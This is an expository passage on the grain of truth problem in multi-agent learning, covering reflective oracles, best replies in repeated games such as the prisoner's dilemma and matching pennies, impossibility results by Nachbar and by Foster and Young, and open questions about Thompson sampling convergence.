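It is easy to find small classes of strategies that contain the best replies to their own members. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gains in any single round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate. One such class contains the strategies that cooperate until some round t, or until the opponent defects, and then defect for ever. If a player believes that its opponent uses one of these, its best reply is to cooperate until it thinks the opponent is likely enough to defect soon, and then to defect for ever. That reply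 is also in the class. But Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein note in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that this property fails if we add tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Some best replies to the larger class are outside it.

A program can use the reflective oracle in their solution to check whether some program outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p, but it may randomise if the probability equals p. Suppose a program checks whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Any definite answer would be wrong. If the oracle answers yes or no with equal chance, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, so the oracle is allowed to randomise and there is no contradiction.

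Players can use the oracle to choose their moves. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Each player asks the oracle which of its two moves is worth more. If the moves are worth the same, the oracle may pick at random, so the players can randomise as the equilibrium requires. Wyeth and colleagues show that one of the strategies computable with such an oracle dominates all the others, meaning that for each other strategy, it gives every sequence of moves at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other strategy gives. A player can use this dominant strategy as its belief about an opponent, and the best reply to that belief is also computable with the oracle.

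### How the solution avoids the impossibility results

Nachbar proved that in many repeated games, no class of strategies can have all of these properties:

- Players learn to predict one another.
- The class stays the same under simple changes, such as renaming the actions.
- For every randomised strategy, the class contains a deterministic one that takes only actions to which the randomised strategy gives more than some fixed probability.
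- Every player always has a nearly best reply in the class.

Wyeth and colleagues' class lacks the deterministic strategies. To prove this, they number all programs and construct a strategy that, in round t, queries the oracle for what program t would do and does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class has a number, and in the round with that number it takes an action to which the constructed strategy gives zero probability.

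Foster and Young's result concerns games in which each payoff is shifted by a small random amount. Two moves then almost never have exactly equal values, so rational players don't randomise, and they fail to learn to predict one another. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable, which rules out shifts by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle can also influence the players' beliefs enough to make two values exactly equal.

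### What remains open

The convergence theorem for unknown games relies on Thompson sampling because a Bayesian player may avoid an action it believes is dangerous and so never learn that the action is safe. With Thompson sampling, the probability that each player's strategy is nearly a best reply tends to 1, even if the players don't know at the start that other players exist.

Like Cohen and Hutter's comparison with the mentor, this theorem evaluates a strategy from the position the player has reached, so it doesn't guarantee that the player avoids traps. It also doesn't bound how long convergence takes. *Attacking the grain of truth problem*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, calls the 2016 result significant progress but objects that Thompson sampling "necessarily sacrifices many horizons" before it converges.

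The oracle is limit-computable, so a program can approximate it. Leike and colleagues' procedure answers the first k questions to a precision of 2⁻ᵏ, runs each program involved for k steps, and rejects any answers that the results contradict, then repeats this with a larger k. But all the players must use the same oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify for real agents. They speculate that a shared oracle might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for the parts of a single mind. Kosoy and Pathak still regard finding a general and natural class as an open problem.

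A set-valued hypothesis avoids the problem by not modelling the opponent. In matching pennies, the hypothesis that the opponent may do anything is true of every opponent. A player who chooses heads or tails with equal chance wins half the rounds on average, whatever the opponent does. But the hypothesis guarantees no more than that even against an opponent who always plays heads, when a player who learned the pattern could win every round.
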